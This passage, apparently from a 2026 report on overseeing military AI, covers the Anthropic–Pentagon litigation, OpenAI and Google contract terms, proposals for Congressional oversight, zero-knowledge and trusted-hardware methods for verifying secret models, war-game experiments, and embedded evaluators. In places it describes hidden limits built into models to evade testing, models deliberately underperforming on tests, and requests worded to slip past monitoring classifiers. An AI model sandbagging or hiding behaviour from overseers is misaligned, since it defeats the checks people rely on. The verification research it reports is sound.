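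His other, weaker example was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the question to media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the question. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

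### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She set aside the designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but found that it had gone much further than changing suppliers.

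The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin saw no reasonable basis to believe that Anthropic would do this. The company could not access a model after delivering it, and the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without bad intent. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

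Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. Katsas replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he also worried an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

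In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic said that Hegseth had abandoned his first justification and now feared that the company would secretly build limits into future models before delivery and that Pentagon testing might miss them. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues showed that this is technically possible. Rao had expressed a related worry at the hearing in May, when she called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But any supplier could deliver a model with hidden faults, so this risk alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

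Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because it appears in a list beside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its limits openly. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also quotes Henderson's warning that the majority's definition would treat any contractor as a risk if it enforced limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. She expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially declared a security threat.

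The two courts could both be right about the designations, because the laws use different definitions. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Their views on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, while the D.C. majority thought that the Pentagon had excluded the company only for refusing a contract term. They may have differed partly because Lin also had to consider the ban on unrelated business with contractors, which is difficult to explain as a way of protecting military software.

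On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude until a court overturns the September ruling.

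### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI published parts of its contract after signing it on 27 February, and revised the terms a few days later. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from companies. It also prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not always require such control, so this limit is narrower than Anthropic's.

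The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the government use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

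| Supplier | Permitted uses | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those in its military usage policy | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Neither prompts nor risk scores |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans | Ban where law or policy requires human control | Some use, through its own classifiers and cleared staff |
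| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | Not without appropriate human oversight | Not without appropriate human oversight | Not publicly known |

Anthropic had the strictest terms but no way to check whether the Pentagon followed them, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and may be better able to detect violations. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that safeguards and monitoring matter more than the exact wording. He was glad that OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, for the time being, and that it planned to start with the least risky uses.

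Barak also argues that monitoring need not be perfect, because mass surveillance requires a huge number of requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, if OpenAI's classifiers flagged only 1 in 10,000 requests in a surveillance campaign, a million requests would still set off about 100 alarms, and the chance of no alarms would be practically zero (0.9999^1,000,000).

A commenter on Barak's essay replied that surveillance requests may look exactly like ordinary data analysis. The classifiers might then flag none of them, however many there were. They could also raise too many false alarms. If they correctly flagged 100 surveillance requests but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of 10 million innocent ones, the 100 real alarms would be hidden among 10,000 false ones. Somebody with a clearance would have to investigate them all and would need to know why each analyst had made the request.

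The commenter suggested looking for patterns across many requests instead, but doubted that OpenAI could be even 50% confident of stopping a Pentagon that acted in bad faith. Barak accepted that detecting surveillance would need different methods from those companies use to detect cyberattacks and bioweapons, but thought the same general process of testing and adding safeguards would work.

Another commenter pointed out that the Pentagon could legally try to get around the models' safeguards with carefully worded requests unless the contract forbade it. If the system kept no record of the requests, OpenAI might never find out. OpenAI's engineers work alongside military users, but that does not guarantee that anyone will tell them about a sensitive project.

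Even a supplier that found a violation might have trouble acting on it. OpenAI says it could end the contract. But Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts whom the commenter quoted, explained that contractors usually cannot do this when the government breaks the terms. Prototype agreements can give them broader rights, though she did not know whether OpenAI had negotiated any. Since the evidence would be secret, the company might have to make its case to the same officials who had approved the use.

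### Who should decide what is lawful

The Pentagon has a strong argument that elected governments should decide how their armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A supplier also knows too little about a secret operation to judge it well, and soldiers need to know that their software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

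Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and only wanted to exclude two uses in advance. In principle, the two sides were not far apart on this question. Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for some purposes, and the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, a change Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the government could also penalise Anthropic for refusing.

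The "all lawful uses" standard protects people only if the law is clear and somebody can check that officials follow it. The government's secret interpretation of the law can be wrong, as it was about the NSA's collection of telephone records.

The law may also permit surveillance that became practical only recently. Government agencies can often buy Americans' location records and other personal data without a warrant. Analysts could never read all of it, but an AI model could combine millions of records into profiles of individuals. This could comply with a contract that permits use for lawful purposes and still be the kind of surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

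These are good reasons to distrust a promise of legality that nobody outside can check, but they give less support for relying on suppliers, because Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its bans either. Congress would have more right than a company to set such limits, and it can demand secret records to see whether the Pentagon follows them.

Suppliers still have knowledge the government needs. If Anthropic is right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous warfare, the Pentagon should want every supplier whose model has the same fault to say so. The designation may discourage such warnings. Employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, so they evidently thought the case mattered to them too.

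### Deeks's proposals and Patel's objections

Ashley Deeks, who described secret decisions made with opaque AI as a double black box, wants Congress to pass a "framework statute" for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. Under that law, the president must approve a CIA covert action in writing before it starts and explain why it is necessary. The president must also inform the intelligence committees, normally in advance, and report significant changes later. A similar law for AI could require a senior official to approve each high-risk use in writing and inform Congress.

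Deeks would also ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons. In Just Security, she proposes regular reports to Congress, like those it already gets on offensive cyber operations, and a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She suggests that the executive branch review high-risk tools through a formal interagency process, as the Obama administration did for targeted killings. Her book also calls for a board of outside experts with access to classified information, and for the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it tests its systems.

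Patel agrees that reports to Congress would be an improvement, but she doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert action is a separate event that officials can describe before it starts. An AI system that supports commanders may run continuously and produce thousands of recommendations, so it is unclear when officials should notify Congress. A single notice when the system first goes into use would soon be out of date, while a notice for every recommendation would give the committees more than they could read.

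Congress could partly solve this by requiring the Pentagon to report when it gives an existing model a new kind of task, replaces the model, or measures an error rate above an agreed limit. Such a rule would have required a report on the move from Claude to other models in Maven, with test results for the replacements. Errors that accumulate while nothing changes would be harder to catch, and the Pentagon would have to check a regular sample of the system's answers to find them.

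Patel also asks whether members of Congress and their staff could understand what they received. They might need case studies or simulations as well as lists of systems. A joint committee with its own experts would help, but only if its members wanted to challenge the agencies. Patel thinks many may not want to, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

Patel is also pessimistic about public explanations, because agencies that prefer secrecy could satisfy the requirement with vague statements about responsible AI. She therefore wants Congress to require more specific disclosures, such as redacted versions of surveillance court opinions that deal with AI. Agencies have released other opinions from that court without revealing everything about their methods, which suggests they could say more about AI than they do.

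Both Patel and Deeks support an expert board, possibly modelled on the privacy board. Patel says the privacy board would need a much broader mission and more money to cover national security AI. A new board would also need a more secure way of filling its seats than the privacy board has. Patel would also strengthen the agencies' own privacy offices by guaranteeing them staff and direct access to Congress, so that some oversight could continue if a board stopped working.

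Deeks hoped that technology companies might be a further check, because the government needs their products and they know how those products work. Patel doubted this in 2025 because AI companies were campaigning for military use of AI and against regulation. Anthropic resisted more than Patel expected, and the public learned a great deal from its lawsuit. But the Pentagon found other suppliers within months, so a company's refusal is a weak check when its competitors will take the work.

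## Proving a property of a secret system without revealing it

Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon obeyed the company's limits on Claude, because the evidence was secret. Arms control inspectors have a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real, but it will not show them the design.

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physicists have adapted the idea to warheads, and computer scientists are adapting it to AI models.

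### A warhead check that hides the warhead

Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Engineers also designed devices that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light. But the host country might rig the electronics to show green, and inspectors might hide something in the device that copies the measurements.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explained their protocol with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair hold the same large number of marbles, which she picks at random and keeps secret. Bob checks nine of the pairs. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If the totals match, the bags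 held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out what that number was.

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who defended the company's Pentagon contract, was at Microsoft Research when he and the two Princeton physicists wrote *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The paper describes a version for real inspections. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a grid of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the detectors would normally record an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads them with the image's complement, like a photographic negative.

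The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host preloads a tube by privately exposing it to neutrons.

Take one detector, with invented numbers. With nothing in the way, the beam would produce 5,000 bubbles. A genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for only 1,200, so the host preloads 3,800. After the test, the inspector counts

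3,800 + 1,200 = 5,000.

Every detector ends up with about 5,000 bubbles, regardless of the warhead's internal design. The inspector sees a uniform image and learns only that the item matches. The random variation in the counts, typically about 71 bubbles (√5,000), also reveals nothing about the design, because it is statistically the same as it would be with no warhead present.

Now suppose a fake lets through only enough neutrons to make 900 bubbles. The total is then 4,700, which is 300 too low, or about 4.2 standard deviations. A genuine warhead would give a total that low by chance less than once in 50,000 tests.

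A dishonest host could prepare a special detector for the fake, with 4,100 bubbles instead of 3,800, so that the total is again 5,000. The inspector therefore chooses at random which detector goes with which item. If the inspector swaps the two detectors, the fake scores 4,700 and the genuine reference warhead scores 5,300. The host has a 1 in 2 chance of not being caught in one round, and a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) over five. If the host has cheated, a swap also reveals something about the warhead's design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

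### Experiments and remaining problems

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, using seven detectors and a target of about 1,200 bubbles. A matching pattern produced only ordinary random variation. The researchers then altered the pattern in four ways. In three cases the difference was far too large to be chance. In the fourth, where one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, chance would produce a difference that large 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test.

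Neutron images cannot always distinguish weapon materials from carefully chosen substitutes. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports an experiment that used high-energy X-rays instead, because each isotope absorbs them at its own energies. After passing through the object, the beam hit a foil. In a real inspection, the foil would contain warhead isotopes in amounts known only to the host, so inspectors could compare two warheads without learning what was in either. The experiment distinguished uranium from lead.

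The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because inspectors see the scrambled measurements. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) shows how to reconstruct a simple, symmetrical object from many single readings. The mathematics leaves out the secret foil, so the result does not break the MIT method, but it suggests that a host should limit the number of readings.

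Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, praised the inspector's late choice but found two serious weaknesses in the 2014 proposal. A match shows only that the items are alike, so they could all be empty containers unless inspectors already know that one is a real warhead. Inspectors might take that warhead from a deployed missile, but would then have to make sure nobody swapped it. The check can also leak secrets when something goes wrong. If the neutron source failed to switch on, an inspector would count 3,800 bubbles and could easily calculate the 1,200.

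Sandia has since built two systems that need no secret preload. Each has a single detector inside a rotating mask, with one warhead on either side. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, so whenever the mask blocks radiation from part of one warhead, it lets through radiation from the same part of the other. If the warheads are identical, the total radiation reaching the detector stays constant as the mask turns. Inspectors can examine all the equipment, and during the test they see only whether an alarm goes off.

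*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports twenty laboratory trials of the neutron version, in which alarm rates for non-matching items agreed with the team's predictions. In August 2025 the team took this system and COGNIZANT, the gamma-ray version, to Pantex, the weapons plant in Texas, and measured two assemblies that resembled nuclear weapons but had no explosives or electronics. Marleau (2025) writes in the final report on COGNIZANT that the data let the team demonstrate both a match and a mismatch. But inspectors have no treaty under which to use any of these methods. As Fichtlscherer and colleagues note, New START has expired and no nuclear arms control agreement is in force.

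### Signed test results

An AI model is easier to identify than a warhead because it is a computer file. A developer can calculate the file's hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, and publish it as a commitment to that model. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but if the developer later presents a different model, its hash will not match the published one.

Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggested something similar for warheads. Someone would photograph the detectors after a test but leave the film undeveloped. The host could then check the detectors privately for leaked secrets, and the inspector could later use the photographs to confirm that the host had not altered the detectors.

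A commitment identifies the model but does not show how it performed. Trusted hardware can provide that evidence. It is a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip calculates the hash of any software loaded there, then signs a statement with a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

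In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such hardware to test a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In their design, the developer sends the encrypted model to the chip, and an auditor sends the encrypted test questions and scoring program. The chip runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's files, so an agency could use this method to run a classified benchmark on a company's private model.

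The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. It was slow because the sealed area worked only on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion weights on up to eight graphics processors. Switching the protection on slowed the model by only about 1.5% to 3%, although badly configured software could slow it by 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection could withstand an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI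 x Crypto* (2026) reports similarly small slowdowns for smaller models, under 7% for one with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

Companies have begun to use the technology. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets customers verify which model and standing instructions it is running, and says that Anthropic has published its own design. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns of a substantial gap between demonstrations and everyday systems. An important open question for safety is how to investigate an incident when nobody can look inside the sealed area.

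### Mathematical proofs about models

Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. The developer commits to a model's weights, runs the model, and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the output from the given input. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Much of a model's work is adding up huge numbers of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common way to check such a sum, called sumcheck. The developer claims a total. In each round the checker sends a random number, which the developer must use to combine the terms into a list half as long. A sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) shrinks to a single value in 30 rounds, and the checker compares that value with the commitments. A false total would almost certainly cause a mismatch. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each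 input and output appear together in an agreed table.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. One system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Language models normally make a new pass for each token they write, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer this way would take 18 days. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once, though mostly for much smaller models.

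| Method | Weights in the model | What it shows | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware, ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion | This model got this score on this test | About 110 times slower than a graphics processor |
| Trusted hardware, graphics processors (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion | Which software is running | About 1.5% to 3% slower |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | This model produced this output in one pass | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
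| DeepProve | 270 million | This model wrote this whole answer | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | This model reaches a stated value on text an auditor chose | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | The developer carried out one step of fine-tuning as stated | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times slower than the step itself |

The figures for the proof systems come from Xia and colleagues, who caution against comparing them directly. The system in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closest to proving a test score, but its times are totals for separately timed operations, not measurements of a complete run.

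Xia and colleagues also list a company's report of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights. That is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies its method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Its proofs are equally small and quick to check for a model of any size, but that does not make them quick to produce.

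Some faster methods give up part of the secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a calculation by a model with 7 billion weights. But the faster method's proofs include some of the model's weights, which would be unacceptable for a secret model. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and offers a way to choose which layers to check when time is short, but a full guarantee requires checking every layer.

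### A public test on a classified network

Suppose that university researchers want to know how often a secret military model invents facts when it summarises conflicting documents. Trusted hardware could let them find out without a clearance:

1. The agency publishes a hash that covers the model, its standing instructions and the software around it.
2. The researchers then publish 3,000 new test questions and a scoring program. The agency can no longer train the model on these questions, because that would change the hash.
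3. Cleared staff copy the questions and program onto the classified network and load them into trusted hardware with the model.
4. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement with the hashes and the score, say 2,970 out of 3,000.
5. An official checks that the statement contains nothing else and releases it.
6. The researchers check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

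The researchers learn that this model failed on 1% of their questions, but they do not see its weights or answers. The score can take only 3,001 values, so it reveals no more than 12 yes-or-no answers would. Researchers could learn much more by running many different tests, for example one on each secret subject, so the agency would want to limit the number of tests, as with the X-ray readings of a warhead.

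The researchers would also need to know about every attempt. A model that fails 1% of questions has a 5% chance of answering 300 without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). If the agency secretly made 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one perfect score. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, results are published in a public log, but the agency would also have to commit to each test before running it.

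A cryptographic proof could replace the trusted hardware if the questions were multiple choice, because the model can answer each in a single pass. At zkLLM's speed for a model with 13 billion weights, 3,000 questions would take 28 days on one graphics processor or about three days on ten. That is far too slow for daily use but perhaps acceptable for a test that an agency runs once per model. The most capable models would probably take longer because they are likely to be much larger.

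### What a signed score leaves open

Like the experts' approval of the Skipjack cipher, the score covers only the property tested. Some models also deliberately underperform on tests, and a signature cannot reveal this.

The test questions may also differ from the requests made in secret use. A signature proves that the agency ran the 3,000 tests, but the 3*W*/*n* bound for clean results depends on *W*, which outsiders do not know. Cleared staff could run a second test on a random sample of real requests and release only the score, but outsiders would have to trust them to draw the sample and decide the right answers honestly.

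The tested model may not be the one soldiers use. As in the empty container problem, the agency could commit to a well-behaved model, test it, and run another one in Maven. Even an honest agency might test a modified copy. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama to fit it into their hardware, and it scored 51.4% on general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a graphics processor. They suggest attaching a signed statement to every answer to show which model produced it, but on a classified network only people with access could read those statements. A cleared inspector could solve much of the problem by choosing running servers at random and comparing the hashes of their models with the published one, much as arms inspectors might choose a warhead from an active missile.

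Companies usually use trusted hardware to protect data from the owner of a rented computer. Here it would have to stop the Pentagon from cheating outsiders, which is harder because the Pentagon would have the chips in its own buildings and could ask the NSA for help. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips, and an agency that extracted a signing key could forge any score. Cryptographic proofs avoid this risk, so it is worth continuing to work on them even though they are much slower.

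Finally, the agency has to agree to take part. A country lets foreign inspectors test its warheads because it wants the other side to dismantle warheads too, but university researchers have nothing similar to offer the Pentagon. Congress does, because it controls the budget and could make funding for a classified model depend on a signed score.

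## What public alignment research can do

University researchers can write tests that cleared staff could run on their own, though they cannot order the Pentagon to run them. They can also test public models on military-like tasks, or negotiate access to a company's secrets and publish what they find. All of this would work better if agencies released a few basic facts about their systems.

### Tests that cleared staff can run themselves

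Suppose researchers worry that models summarising several reports leave out contradictions between them. They could publish a program that takes any set of reports, changes one fact in one of them, asks a model for a summary and checks whether the summary mentions the contradiction. Because the program records the change, it can score the summary without anyone having to explain the documents to an outsider. Cleared staff could run it on real intelligence reports and keep the score secret. But planted contradictions may be easier to notice than real ones, so a good score would not prove that the summaries were reliable.

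Interpretability tools can also be used on secret models if someone with a clearance has access to the weights. Military engineers could use a published tool to check whether their fine-tuned model recognises harmful requests and helps anyway, as Cao and colleagues' models did, or has stopped recognising them. They would have to recalibrate the tool for each model, since the refusal pattern that Gupta and colleagues tested worked clearly in only one of five models.

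OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors are the best evidence so far that secretive organisations will accept assessors' own tools. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will use its platform to examine OpenAI's models during training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may also use some of its own tests and software at OpenAI, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both agreements date from November 2026, so it is too early to know what the tools will find.

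Researchers can also publish the outline of a safety case for cleared staff to fill in. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. An outline for a model that writes intelligence summaries would have blanks for the model version, the highest acceptable error rate and the test results. It could also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, the supplier may have retrained the model since the test, or the testers may have left out the hardest documents.

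Khlaaf and West give a scale of four safety integrity levels that could help staff choose an error rate. Level 1 allows at most one failure in 10 uses, and level 4 allows at most one in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a team would need about 30 tests on randomly chosen real requests, with no failures, to support a claim of level 1, and about 30,000 for level 4. Engineers designed these levels for protective equipment such as automatic shutdown systems, so they fit a chatbot only loosely. But they would still make it clear that a few hundred tests are too few to claim level 4.

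If cleared staff never report back, the researchers cannot learn whether their method worked. Staff could reduce this problem by reporting faults in the method, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong, without revealing anything about the model. Another problem is that an agency could complete the outline as a formality and then cite it as proof of safety.

There is little public evidence that military users have adopted any of these methods. Khlaaf and West write that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to create a framework for evaluating models like these, chose the AI industry's "capabilities evaluation" approach over established military safety methods. A new unit for rapid experimentation followed, with few public details about how it would test systems. The task force's choice suggests that the military does borrow from public AI research, although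 Khlaaf and West think it borrowed the wrong part. The Pentagon team that must develop a common method of assessing models by June 2027 will be able to reconsider that choice.

### Public experiments on military-like tasks

Researchers who cannot see military requests can invent similar ones. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models lead eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose actions from a fixed list ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

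All five models in the study showed some escalation, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Tests of a public chatbot may therefore understate the risks of a version with weaker safeguards, though a model without that training also differs from a fine-tuned military one in many other ways.

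Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

These results are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive and were significantly affected by changes to the scenario.

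Other experiments are closer to how officers use AI, with the model advising and a person deciding. Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven showed country-specific biases, often recommending more restraint to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

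Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five models the same crisis scenario and measured how much the meaning of their answers varied. All five were inconsistent, even with the countries' names hidden, so an officer who asks a model only once would not see how much its answer could vary.

The effect of AI advice also depends on who receives it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how advice from an AI affected the way 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. If officers behave the same way, a short training course could make some of them too trusting. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the Pentagon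 would need to repeat the test with its own staff.

None of these experiments can show how often a classified system fails. They used language models that are now several versions out of date and put them in fictional crises, and nobody has suggested that the Pentagon gives a model control of a country. A model may also take more risks if it recognises that it is playing a game. Payne's 95% describes his 21 games and should not be treated as a forecast of what a model would advise in a war.

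Public findings about which types of fault exist and how models differ are more likely to hold in secret deployments than the exact fault rates. If five models from different companies all change their advice when someone rewords the question, a sixth probably will too. Staff with security clearances could then check for the same fault by rewording a sample of real requests. Researchers could make their invented tasks more realistic by using declassified reports and asking retired analysts to write the questions.

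### Working inside a company on agreed terms

Companies also keep secrets, and two recently shared some of theirs with outside researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, much as bank regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can demand that they remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

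METR had already begun work in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

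METR also disagreed in public with Anthropic, its host. Anthropic had judged that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, a broader power than the one it described in October. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

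Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report because it could help other AI developers. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI's terms are stricter, because it can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

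Transluce published the conditions of its access in detail. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests. They may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

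Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

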